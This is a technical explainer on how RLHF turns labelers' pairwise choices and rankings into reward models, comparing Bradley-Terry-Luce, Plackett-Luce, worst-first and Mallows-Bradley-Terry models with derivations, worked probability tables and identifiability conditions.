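# Ranking models for human feedback: Bradley-Terry-Luce for pairs and Plackett-Luce for longer rankings

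## From a labeler's ranking to a trained reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it for tasks where a good answer is easier to recognize than to define. A program can check a sum, but there is no comparable way to check whether a story is engaging. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the story as an example of a task that still needs human preferences. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text.

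The process starts with a prompt, the text that a user sends to a language model, such as a question or an article with a request to summarize it. The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so one prompt can yield many different responses. Developers sample several responses, show them to a labeler and record the labeler's preference. The labeler is often a paid contractor but can also be another AI model.

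Human judgments are too slow and expensive to collect for every response that training will produce, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model that had already learned to summarize Reddit posts. They added a final layer that outputs a single number, so the network takes in a prompt x and a response y and returns a reward r(x, y), which is higher for responses that labelers would prefer. Their public dataset holds 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, whereas the reinforcement learning that followed ran for a million episodes, each with a summary for the reward model to score.

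In that last stage, the model being trained is called the policy. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, partly because a reward model was trained only on certain kinds of responses and its scores for very different ones deserve little trust. Developers can then sample from the improved policy, collect new judgments and repeat the process. Because labelers never grade the policy directly during this stage, mistakes in turning their judgments into rewards affect what the policy learns to do.

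### What a labeler can report

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Response a is correct and simple. Response b is correct but reads like a textbook. Response c is friendly but leaves out the cause, and response d claims that the sky reflects the sea. A labeler who prefers them in that order could report this in several ways, each containing a different set of pairwise facts, meaning statements that one response beats another.

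| Form of feedback | The labeler's report | Pairwise facts | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | a is better than b | 1 | Everything about c and d |
| Winner-only | a is the best of the four | 3: a over b, c and d | The order of b, c and d |
| Top-m, with m = 2 | a first, b second | 5: a over b, c and d; b over c and d | c against d |
| Full ranking | a, b, c, d | 6: every pair | Nothing |
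| Worst-only | d is the worst of the four | 3: a, b and c over d | The order of a, b and c |
| Ranking with a tie | a, then b and c level, then d | 5, plus one judgment of equality | Nothing, if b and c really are equal |

With K responses, the top one beats K − 1 others, the second beats K − 2, and so on. Winner-only feedback therefore gives K − 1 pairwise comparisons, a full ranking gives K(K − 1)/2, and a top-m list gives mK − m(m + 1)/2. Formally, a winner-only judgment is a label from 1 to K, and a full ranking is a permutation of the K responses; *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) defines both.

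The top-two list and the tied ranking both contain five strict preferences, but a tie is different from a missing comparison. A labeler who ties b and c has looked at both and found no difference, while a labeler who stops after second place has expressed no view on c against d. A developer who codes both cases as "no preference" loses this distinction.

A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, but they are not six independent pieces of evidence. Some follow from others, since a ranking that puts a above b and b above c must also put a above c. All six also come from one person in one sitting, whereas six labelers who each judged one pair would have given six separate opinions.

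### Maximum likelihood with two responses

People disagree about responses, and one person's judgments may vary. In the data that Stiennon and colleagues used to train their reward models, labelers agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons, where coin-flipping would give 50%. No reward function can reproduce judgments that contradict each other, but a developer can treat the rewards as setting the *probability* of each judgment, then look for the rewards that make the collected judgments most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood, and *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes reward training in RLHF this way.

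Suppose twelve labelers independently compare responses a and b, and eight prefer a while four prefer b. If each labeler prefers a with probability p, the probability of these twelve answers is p⁸(1 − p)⁴. This is about 0.00024 for p = 1/2, 0.00048 for p = 2/3 and 0.00004 for p = 9/10. All three values are tiny, but only their relative size matters. The probability is highest at p = 2/3, the share of labelers who chose a.

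The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model connects that probability to rewards. In this model, a response's probability of winning is its share of the pair's combined worth, where worth is the exponential of the reward. A winning probability of 2/3 then means that a has twice the worth of b, and that its reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Worths of 4 and 2 fit the twelve answers just as well as worths of 2 and 1, because adding the same amount to both rewards changes no prediction. The developer therefore has to fix the level by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

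Developers rarely collect twelve opinions on one pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that the same labor would cover more comparisons. One label alone can't determine the gap between two rewards, because if the only labeler prefers a, the likelihood keeps rising however large the gap becomes. A reward model avoids this problem because the same network parameters produce the rewards for every prompt. Raising the reward of one simple, correct explanation tends to raise the reward of others like it, and some labeler elsewhere in the data may have preferred the opposite. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, averaged over all the judgments.

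### Four responses, then two, then up to nine

Three OpenAI papers each handled the number of responses differently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labelers pick the best of four responses. They used four because a labeler has to read and understand the prompt before judging, and one reading is enough to compare four responses as well as two. They had ruled out scores on an absolute scale because people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks.

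"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" trains its reward model directly on each labeler's choice among four responses. The loss uses a softmax, which divides the exponential of each response's reward by the sum of all four exponentials, giving probabilities that add up to one. Training raises the probability of the response that the labeler picked. For continuing a text in a given style, 5,000 such choices were enough for good results, while the summarization models were trained on 60,000.

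Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to compare two summaries instead of choosing among four. Labelers rated each pair on a nine-point scale, from confidence that one summary was better to confidence that the other was, but the loss used only the direction of the preference. The team used the confidence ratings for quality control, for example to select clearer cases for the validation set. The team reports changing Ziegler and colleagues' procedure in two ways to get better labels. It sent out comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, and it stayed in close contact with the labelers through instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. It does not list the move from four responses to two among these changes. The paper is therefore not evidence that pairs yield better data than a choice among four, since the team changed the labelers' training and supervision at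 the same time.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which presented InstructGPT, increased the number of responses per prompt again. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses "to speed up comparison collection". A single ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs, and one of nine yields 36. The InstructGPT team still used a pairwise loss, splitting each ranking into all its pairs. Ziegler and colleagues had collected less from each labeler but fitted each answer as a whole instead of splitting it into pairs.

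### Formats in current datasets

Recent public datasets use different formats. HelpSteer3-Preference, which Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA released in 2025, contains 40,476 pairs of responses. Three to five annotators judged each pair using six grades, which range from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction and don't include a tie. Annotators could also reject both responses. Ties still occur because the developers average the three scores that agree most closely and round the result, so mild preferences in opposite directions can round to zero. The developers published these tied pairs but left them out when they trained their own reward models.

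Besides ranking more responses, labelers can provide more information by rating how strong each preference is. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes how developers use these ratings in the pairwise loss, either by requiring a larger gap in reward where the preference is strong or by replacing the yes-or-no label with a number between 0 and 1. It also describes rankings as more informative than pairs but harder for labelers to produce.

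Some annotators choose only the best response instead of ranking them all. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 3,603 annotators in five countries choose the best of four responses. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons. They note that the sets of responses in preference datasets typically hold at most four. Their main concern is that four responses sampled from a single model in the ordinary way often expressed much the same values, so annotators who wanted something else could not show it, and a full ranking would not have helped.

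Researchers sometimes change the form of preference data after collecting it. For a robustness check on the English part of Community Alignment, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands 3,144 four-way choices into 9,432 pairs, three per choice, and reports separate figures for the original choices and the pairs.

Full rankings have become more attractive where an AI model does the labeling. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model rank three, four or five pictures of a simulated robot arm by the arm's progress on its task. They say pairs are popular with human labelers partly because it is hard to rank several candidates that differ only subtly. An AI labeler can return a ranking in a single query and does not tire, though they acknowledge that longer lists may be harder for it to judge too.

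Textbooks and method papers allow for both models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model, calls BTL a popular choice and notes that the more general Plackett-Luce (PL) model also fits the method when several ranked answers are available. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, reports that the developers of the early Starling models trained the reward model with a PL loss on whole rankings. These examples show that both formats are in use, but not how common each is inside the large AI companies, whose private data may differ from the public datasets.

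### Two decisions

A developer with rankings of more than two responses must choose a probability model. The choice is minor for a pair, because the probability of one order determines the probability of the other. Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, so the developer needs a rule that turns four rewards into a probability for each order. The PL model is the usual choice, and it reduces to BTL when there are only two responses.

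The developer must also decide whether to fit each ranking whole or split it into pairs. Suppose a labeler ranks a over b over c. The developer can treat this ranking as a single observation and use the PL model to calculate its probability, or split it into three observations, a over b, a over c and b over c, and fit BTL to them as if they were independent. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), another textbook, presents the summed pairwise loss as the straightforward way to handle a ranking and the PL loss as an alternative. A developer who believes that people rank as the PL model describes can still split every ranking into pairs.

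## The Bradley-Terry-Luce and Plackett-Luce models

The BTL formula turns the rewards of two responses into a probability. Let r(i) be the reward of response i and w(i) = exp(r(i)) its worth. When a labeler compares responses i and j, the probability that i wins is

P(i beats j) = w(i) / [w(i) + w(j)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(i) − r(j)])).

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by w(i) gives the second form, which contains only the difference between the two rewards.

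Suppose that responses a, b and c to the question about the blue sky have worths of 4, 2 and 1. Their rewards are the natural logarithms of these numbers, about 1.39, 0.69 and 0. A labeler prefers a to b with probability 4/6, or 2/3, b to c with probability 2/3, and a to c with probability 4/5. These figures and the others for a, b and c below are calculations from the formulas, not published findings.

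The odds are 2 to 1 for a over b and 2 to 1 for b over c. For a over c they are 4 to 1, the product of the other two. Under BTL, odds multiply like this for any three responses. The converse also holds: if the odds multiply for every three responses, there are worths that put all the pairwise probabilities in BTL form. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show this in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, where they credit the argument to Good (1955) and collect about twenty other ways to arrive at the same formula.

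Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now usually named after them. R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an assumption about how people choose, so some writers add his name. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey of the statistical theory, lists aligning AI models with human preferences among the model's current applications.

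### Building a ranking from the top

Plackett (1975) extended the idea to whole rankings. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, describes Plackett's model as a horse race. Each horse has some probability of winning. Once the winner is known, the other horses compete for second place in a new race, with their original probabilities scaled up to add to one.

In the PL model, a labeler ranks K responses from best to worst by repeatedly picking the best of those that remain. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is its worth divided by the total worth of the remaining responses. The labeler sets the picked response aside and repeats the process until one response is left, which takes last place.

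Let w₁ be the worth of the response in first place, w₂ the worth of the response in second place, and so on. Let S₁ be the combined worth of all K responses, S₂ the combined worth once the winner is gone, and so on. The probability of the ranking is then

P(ranking) = (w₁/S₁) × (w₂/S₂) × (w₃/S₃) × …

with one factor for each place. The last factor is always 1 because only one response remains, so a ranking of K responses involves K − 1 real choices. For worths 4, 2 and 1, the six possible rankings have these probabilities:

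| Ranking | First pick, from all three | Second pick, from the two left | Probability | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a: 4/7 | b over c: 2/3 | 40/105 | 38.1 |
| a, c, b | a: 4/7 | c over b: 1/3 | 20/105 | 19.0 |
| b, a, c | b: 2/7 | a over c: 4/5 | 24/105 | 22.9 |
| b, c, a | b: 2/7 | c over a: 1/5 | 6/105 | 5.7 |
| c, a, b | c: 1/7 | a over b: 2/3 | 10/105 | 9.5 |
| c, b, a | c: 1/7 | b over a: 1/3 | 5/105 | 4.8 |

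In every Plackett-Luce model, the most probable ranking lists the responses in order of worth, as *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) points out. Here, a labeler gives that ranking less than 40% of the time and the exact reverse about 5% of the time.

With K = 2, the only factor other than 1 is w₁/(w₁ + w₂), so PL reduces to BTL. With more responses, the first factor is the probability that a particular response is the winner, and it equals the softmax of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues used this choice model when their labelers picked the best of four responses. The probability of a top-m list is the product of the first m factors, so the same worths give a probability for winner-only feedback, a partial list or a full ranking. Zhu and colleagues present both the winner probability and the ranking probability for RLHF.

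The same formulas have other names in other fields. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) calls the model of how a winner is chosen the multinomial logit, and *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) calls the model of a whole ranking the exploded logit.

### Derivation from Luce's choice axiom

Why should a labeler choose in proportion to worth? Luce's argument starts with what happens to the probabilities when some of the options disappear. Let T be the full set of responses on offer and S a smaller set taken from it. Write P_T(i) for the probability that the labeler picks i from T. Under Luce's choice axiom,

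P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (the sum of P_T(k) over every k in S).

Removing options therefore scales up the probabilities of the remaining ones by the same factor. In the example, the labeler picks a from all three responses with probability 4/7 and b with probability 2/7. Removing c raises a's probability to 4/7 divided by 6/7, which is 2/3.

The axiom also lets us split one choice into two steps. In Marden's example of four soft drinks, the probability that Coke is the favorite equals the probability that the favorite is Coke or Pepsi, multiplied by the probability that Coke beats Pepsi. For the three responses, the probability that a or b wins is 6/7, and the probability that a beats b is 2/3, so the probability that a wins is 6/7 × 2/3 = 4/7.

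Because the remaining probabilities all grow by the same factor, the odds between any two of them stay fixed. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), means that the odds between two responses do not depend on which others are on offer. The odds of choosing a over b are 2 to 1 whether c is present, absent, or replaced by another response. IIA is an assumption about how people choose, and a later section covers the evidence against it.

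The softmax formula follows in one step, as Hamilton and colleagues show. Define each response's worth as its probability of being the pick from the full set T, multiplied by any positive constant. Substitute these worths into the axiom, and the constant cancels:

P_S(i) = w(i) / (the sum of w(k) over every k in S).

If S contains two responses, this is the BTL formula. The free constant corresponds to the level of the rewards, which the developer fixes by convention.

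Getting from single choices to rankings takes one more assumption. The PL formula follows from Luce's axiom if the labeler ranks from the top by repeated choice, and if each pick depends on the earlier ones only through which responses are left. Marden notes that choice probabilities do not by themselves yield probabilities for rankings. A labeler could satisfy the axiom whenever asked for a single winner and still rank by some other procedure, such as crossing out bad responses one at a time. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), which describes a software package for fitting PL, nevertheless presents the ranking formula as a consequence of the axiom.

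### Derivation from Gumbel noise

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a different model of comparison, in which a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next. In human feedback, this means each response gets a score equal to its reward plus random noise, and the labeler prefers the response with the higher score. Thurstone used normally distributed noise, which gives probabilities close to BTL's but not identical.

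A different kind of noise, independent and double exponential, makes Thurstone's model exactly equivalent to Luce's choice axiom. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, a 1977 paper by John Yellott, credits Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley with this result. Most writers now call the double exponential distribution the Gumbel distribution. A standard Gumbel variable falls at or below g with probability exp(−exp(−g)). Its standard deviation is about 1.28, well above the gap of 0.69 between the rewards of a and b, and its upper tail is longer than its lower one.

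To see why sorting these scores gives a PL ranking, write X(i) for the score of response i, which is r(i) plus its own independent Gumbel noise. The probability that X(i) is at most x is

exp(−exp(−[x − r(i)])) = exp(−w(i) × exp(−x)).

We can convert each score into a time, T(i) = exp(−X(i)), so that a higher score means an earlier time. The probability that T(i) is later than t is exp(−w(i)t), so T(i) behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that rings at random, at an average rate of w(i) per minute. Sorting the scores from highest to lowest therefore lists the alarms in the order in which they ring.

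For response i to come first, its alarm must ring at some time t while all the others are still silent. The density for i ringing at t is w(i) × exp(−w(i)t), and each other alarm j is still silent at t with probability exp(−w(j)t). Multiplying these gives w(i) × exp(−Wt), where W is the combined worth of all the responses. Integrating over t from zero to infinity gives w(i)/W, which is the softmax probability, or the BTL probability when there are only two responses.

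The probabilities for later places follow because the alarms are memoryless. If an alarm has not rung by time t, its remaining wait has the same distribution as its wait at the start. After the first alarm rings, the others effectively start over, and each one's chance of ringing next is its share of their total worth. Repeating this for every place gives the PL formula. A developer can therefore simulate rankings by adding Gumbel noise to each reward and sorting.

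The two derivations describe different mental processes. In the Gumbel account, the labeler forms one impression of each response and sorts them all at once. A labeler who chooses in stages could form new impressions for each pick. Marden points out that these two procedures generally give different ranking probabilities but agree when the noise is Gumbel. He is inclined to call the agreement "a bit of a fluke", though he allows that he may be wrong. He also states Yellott's theorem that, with three or more items and independent noise of the same shape on each, only Gumbel noise satisfies the choice axiom. For pairs alone, other noise distributions also satisfy it, which limits what can be learned from pairs (see the next section).

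Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why people's impressions might have Gumbel noise. The argument assumes that an impression results from many small stimuli. If a person averages them, the impression has a normal distribution, as Thurstone assumed. If the strongest stimulus determines the impression, then for many common kinds of stimuli it has a Gumbel distribution. Nobody knows which of these describes a labeler reading two summaries, so the argument makes Gumbel noise plausible but doesn't establish it.

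The stronger reason to use Gumbel noise is convenience. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* notes that with normal noise, the probability that an option wins among several has no closed formula. With Gumbel noise, calculating it takes one division. The choice may not matter much for pairs, because Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. Marden conjectures that the same is true of choices from larger sets, but he bases this on calculations for pairs, so it is weaker support for treating the choice of noise as unimportant in long rankings.

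### Why pairs from a ranking obey BTL

In the table above, a comes before c in three rankings: a, b, c; a, c, b; and b, a, c. Their probabilities add up to 84/105, or 4/5, which is what BTL gives for a against c alone. The probability that a comes before b and the probability that b comes before c are both 70/105, or 2/3, which also matches BTL.

In the Gumbel derivation, the order of a and c in the final ranking depends only on which of them has the higher score, not on b's score. A labeler who sees only a and c compares the same two scores.

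Choosing in stages gives the same answer. At the first stage where the labeler picks either a or c, a is four times as likely to be picked, because its worth is four times as large. Picking b first delays the choice between a and c but doesn't change its odds. The labeler can rank a before c either by picking a first, with probability 4/7, or by picking b first and then a, with probability 2/7 × 4/5. These probabilities add up to 4/5.

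The same reasoning works for any subset of the responses. If a ranking of nine responses follows a PL model, the order of any four of them follows a PL model with the same worths, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) points out that it therefore makes no difference to the analysis whether an assessor ranked only the smaller set or ranked everything and the other responses were removed later.

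This holds only if the choice of pair does not depend on the ranking. Suppose a developer always keeps the top two responses and discards the third. The pair kept is a and b when the ranking is a, b, c or b, a, c. Response a is ahead in 40 of those 64 cases, which is 5/8, while BTL gives 2/3. Keeping all the pairs, or choosing which to keep before seeing the ranking, avoids this distortion.

### Ranking from the best down or the worst up

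Under PL, ranking from the best response down differs from ranking from the worst response up. Suppose a labeler removes the worst response first, then the worst of those left, and so on. In a seemingly natural model of this process, the labeler removes each response with probability proportional to the inverse of its worth. The inverse worths of a, b and c are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so c goes first with probability 1/(7/4) = 4/7, or 60/105. But in the PL table, c comes last with probability 40/105 + 24/105 = 64/105.

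*Learning Rank Functionals* (2014) calls the elimination procedure reverse PL. In the example, reverse PL gives every pair the same probabilities as ordinary PL: a comes before b with probability 2/3, b before c with probability 2/3, and a before c with probability 4/5. The two models differ only in how they combine the pairs into rankings.

The difference comes from the shape of the Gumbel noise, whose long upper tail makes very high scores more common than very low ones. Under PL, the weakest response therefore ranks first (15 times in 105) more often than the strongest ranks last (11 times in 105). If the noise has the opposite sign, its long tail points downward, and sorting the scores gives the worst-first model.

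Marden, building on a result in Luce's 1959 book, proves that a labeler can satisfy the choice axiom in both directions, from best to worst and from worst to best, only if all the responses are equally good. His proof uses three items. Set the worth of the first to 1 and call the other two worths B and C. If the ranking "first, second, third" has the same probability in both directions, then C must equal B². If the ranking "first, third, second" does too, then B must equal C². The only positive numbers that satisfy both equations are B = C = 1.

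The running example happens to meet the first of these conditions, because the worth of c relative to a is 1/4, the square of b's relative worth of 1/2. Both models therefore give the ranking a, b, c a probability of 40/105. The ranking a, c, b has probability 20/105 under PL and 24/105 under worst-first elimination.

This matters when labelers report the worst response. Fitting those reports with a softmax of the negative rewards, which mirrors the formula for the best response, assumes the worst-first model and so conflicts with using PL for the same labelers' full rankings. A developer who wants to stay within PL needs to calculate the probability that a response comes last by adding up the probabilities of all rankings that end with it.

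Some statisticians use the data to estimate the order in which people fill the places in a ranking. *Algorithms and diagnostics for the analysis of preference rankings* (2018) describes an extended PL model, introduced by Mollica and Tardella in 2014, that adds a parameter for this order. Filling the places from first to last gives ordinary PL, and filling them from last to first gives the backward version. The model also allows other orders, such as when a labeler chooses the best response, then the worst, and then the ones in between.

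### Multiplying the pairs instead

Another way to get a model of rankings from BTL is to multiply the probabilities of all the pairs. For the ranking a, b, c, this gives 2/3 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 16/45, or 32/90. The other five rankings give 16/90, 16/90, 4/90, 4/90 and 2/90. The six products add up to 74/90 rather than 1, so we divide each by the total. The result is the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model, which gives the rankings probabilities of 32/74, 16/74, 16/74, 4/74, 4/74 and 2/74.

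The missing 16/90 is the probability that the judgments contradict each other. A labeler who judges each pair independently might prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which is a cycle. This cycle has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 8/90, and so does the opposite cycle. To produce a ranking by this method, a labeler must discard any set of judgments that contains a cycle and start again.

*On the Babington Smith Class of Models for Rankings* (Joe and Verducci, 1993) credits the general idea to Babington Smith, who proposed in 1950 to build rankings from paired comparisons. His version allows a separate probability for every pair, so it has K(K − 1)/2 parameters. Marden recounts that Mallows simplified it in 1957 by using the BTL formula for those probabilities, which leaves one worth per response. The weight of a ranking is then the product of the responses' worths, each raised to the number of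 responses ranked below it. For the ranking a, b, c, the weight is 4² × 2¹ × 1⁰ = 32.

The three models compare as follows for worths 4, 2 and 1:

| Outcome | PL, best first | Worst first | Mallows-Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 40/105 (38.1%) | 40/105 (38.1%) | 32/74 (43.2%) |
| a, c, b | 20/105 (19.0%) | 24/105 (22.9%) | 16/74 (21.6%) |
| b, a, c | 24/105 (22.9%) | 20/105 (19.0%) | 16/74 (21.6%) |
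| b, c, a | 6/105 (5.7%) | 10/105 (9.5%) | 4/74 (5.4%) |
| c, a, b | 10/105 (9.5%) | 6/105 (5.7%) | 4/74 (5.4%) |
| c, b, a | 5/105 (4.8%) | 5/105 (4.8%) | 2/74 (2.7%) |
| a ahead of b | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.3% |
| b ahead of c | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.3% |
| a ahead of c | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.5% |
| a first | 57.1% | 61.0% | 64.9% |
| c last | 61.0% | 57.1% | 64.9% |

The Mallows-Bradley-Terry model starts from BTL probabilities, but the pairs in its rankings no longer follow them. Before the labeler discards the cycles, a beats b with probability 60/90 and b beats a with probability 30/90. One cycle has a ahead of b and the other has b ahead of a, so discarding both removes 8/90 from each side. That leaves 52/90 against 22/90, and a's share rises from 66.7% to 70.3%. Removing the same amount from both sides always increases the larger share. Marden warns that the pair probabilities in the formula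 apply when one comparison is the whole experiment, not to pairs in a finished ranking.

No choice of worths would fix the mismatch, because BTL requires the odds of a over c to equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. In the Mallows-Bradley-Terry rankings, that product is (52/22)², or about 5.6, while the actual odds of a over c are 64 to 10, or 6.4. The presence of c also changes the probability that a beats b, whereas under PL that probability is 2/3 whether or not c is there.

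The Mallows-Bradley-Terry model has one advantage over PL. Inverting every worth and reversing every ranking leaves its probabilities unchanged, so a labeler who ranks from the worst response up follows the same model as one who ranks from the best down.

The Mallows-Bradley-Terry model is much harder to compute than PL. It divides by a total, 74/90 in the example, to make the probabilities add up to one. This total is a sum over every possible ranking, and it changes whenever the worths change. For nine responses, the most that the InstructGPT labelers ranked at once, the sum has 362,880 terms, while the PL formula needs eight divisions. Developers who split rankings into pairs also multiply BTL probabilities, but they leave out this total, so they are not fitting the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model. A later section explains what their method estimates.

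Probably none of these models literally describes how someone ranks several pieces of text. Marden suggests that people probably use a complicated mixture of methods. Someone might first pick the worst item, then sort the rest into groups and compare pairs within each group.

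## What pairs can reveal about preferences and what needs longer rankings

Even a developer with unlimited judgments could not learn everything about the rewards, because different rewards can predict exactly the same judgments. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it.

If every labeler follows the same PL model, pairs and longer rankings both identify the ratios between the items' worths. The odds of a over b in a pair are w(a)/w(b), and a developer who knows these ratios can calculate the probability of any longer ranking. Longer rankings are more useful when the developer doubts the model, because the developer can use them to test the noise in labelers' judgments and they can reveal groups of labelers whose opposite tastes cancel out in pairs.

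### The level and scale of the rewards

Neither pairs nor longer rankings can determine the overall level of the rewards. Multiplying the worths 4, 2 and 1 by ten adds about 2.3 to every reward but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probability of picking response a first is 40/70, which is still 4/7, and the probability of then picking b over c is 20/30, which is still 2/3. Every factor in the PL formula divides one worth by a sum of worths, so the ten cancels at each stage, however many responses are ranked.

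Labelers normally compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt does not change the predicted preferences. A reward of 3 for a story and 1 for a recipe therefore does not mean that the story is the better response. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would make rewards comparable across prompts, and Zhu and colleagues note that their theory extends to such comparisons.

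The scale of the rewards has a similar problem. Suppose each response's score is its reward plus s times a standard Gumbel variable, so that a larger s means a noisier labeler. Dividing every score by s does not change their order, and the BTL formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(i) − r(j)]/s)).

In the PL formula, exp(r/s) likewise replaces each worth, so only the ratio r/s matters. Rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 with s = 1 therefore give the same probabilities for pairs and rankings as rewards of 2.77, 1.39 and 0 with s = 2. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott proves this equivalence for noise of any shape and choices among any number of options.

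A small gap between fitted rewards could therefore come from careful labelers with a mild preference or careless labelers with a strong one. The usual BTL formula sets s to 1 by convention. Data can reveal relative noise if we assume that two labelers share the same rewards. If one labeler's log-odds are then half as large as the other's in every comparison, that labeler's noise is twice as large. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to preference data but does not treat it as a measure of labeling noise, because disagreement can also come from vague tasks or real differences in taste.

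### Comparisons that connect the responses

Suppose each response has its own separate worth. We can draw a point for each response and a line between any two that labelers compare. If the lines connect all the points, unlimited data determine every reward gap. For example, if labelers compare a with b and b with c, and each gap is ln 2, then the gap between a and c is ln 2 + ln 2 = ln 4, even if nobody compares a with c. But if labelers only compare a with b and d with e, we can raise the rewards of d and e by the same amount without changing the predictions for either pair.

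*A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) represents a ranking of several responses as one link that joins them all. Connecting nine responses takes at least eight pairs, four rankings of three, or one ranking of nine. Longer rankings connect the responses with fewer tasks, but eight well-chosen pairs identify the same gaps between their scores.

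A reward model shares its parameters across responses, which changes the condition. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ lists the features and θ their weights. A comparison of responses y₁ and y₂ depends on the weights only through the reward gap, θ·[φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)]. The data determine all the weights if the feature differences span the parameter space, meaning that any change in the weights would alter at least one reward gap.

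For example, suppose the features are correctness, simplicity and prompt length. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so its length cancels and we can't learn its weight from any comparison. If labelers only compared equally correct responses, the weight on correctness would stay unknown too. Ranking more responses helps only if their features differ in new ways. For responses a, b and c, the feature difference between a and c is the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c, so a ranking of four responses contains six pairs but at most three independent feature differences.

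Zhu and colleagues measure error in a way that reflects this limit. They weight the errors in θ by a matrix averaged from the feature differences. An error in a direction along which no compared pair differs counts as zero, so their proof that the estimates converge does not cover those directions.

They also require the parameters to sum to zero, "to ensure the identifiability" of the true ones. This works when each response has its own parameter. The rewards 1.39, 0.69 and 0 become 0.69, 0 and −0.69, which fixes their level without changing the gaps between them. Han and Xu use the same constraint for this purpose. With general features, the constraint can rule out the true weights. For example, if the true weights on correctness and simplicity are both 1, they sum to 2 and violate it. The constraint is harmless only when adding the same number to every weight changes no reward gap, for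 instance because every response's features add up to the same total. It also removes only one unknown, so with three features the comparisons still have to determine the other two.

### When one response always wins

Unlimited data would determine the reward gaps between connected responses, but a finite sample may not yield an estimate. If ten labelers all prefer a to b, no finite reward gap maximizes the likelihood, just as with the single label discussed earlier.

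The reward gap between whole groups of responses can also grow without limit. Suppose a and b each win some of their comparisons with each other, and so do c and d, but c and d lose every comparison with a or b. Raising the rewards of a and b by the same amount makes the results between the groups more probable without changing the probabilities of the results within each group. The gap between the groups therefore keeps growing during fitting, while the gaps within each group stay finite.

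In 1957, Lester Ford gave the condition that rules this out for pairs, and David Hunter extended it to PL rankings in 2004. For every way of dividing the responses into two nonempty groups, some response in each group must beat some response in the other. The likelihood then has a finite maximum, which is unique once we fix the level. A single ranking can't meet this condition, because nothing ranks above its top response. The rankings a, b, c and c, b, a together meet it, but a, b, c and b, a, c do not, because c is last in both.

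Under BTL and PL every upset has some probability, so enough repeated judgments on connected responses will meet the condition. RLHF datasets rarely have such repetition, and developers rely on shared parameters instead. For a linear reward, the likelihood has no finite maximum if some change in the weights would favor the winner in at least one comparison and never favor the loser. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the parameter vector has length at most B. A maximum always exists within that limit, but when one response always wins, the size of the estimated gap may depend more on B than on the labelers' judgments.

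### Testing the noise with three options

The previous section derived both models from rewards with independent Gumbel noise. Pairs cannot confirm that the noise is Gumbel, because the noise affects the result of a pair only through the difference between two noise terms. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, which gives the BTL formula. Flipping the sign of the noise leaves the distribution of that difference unchanged, so the worst-first model gives every pair the same probability as PL does.

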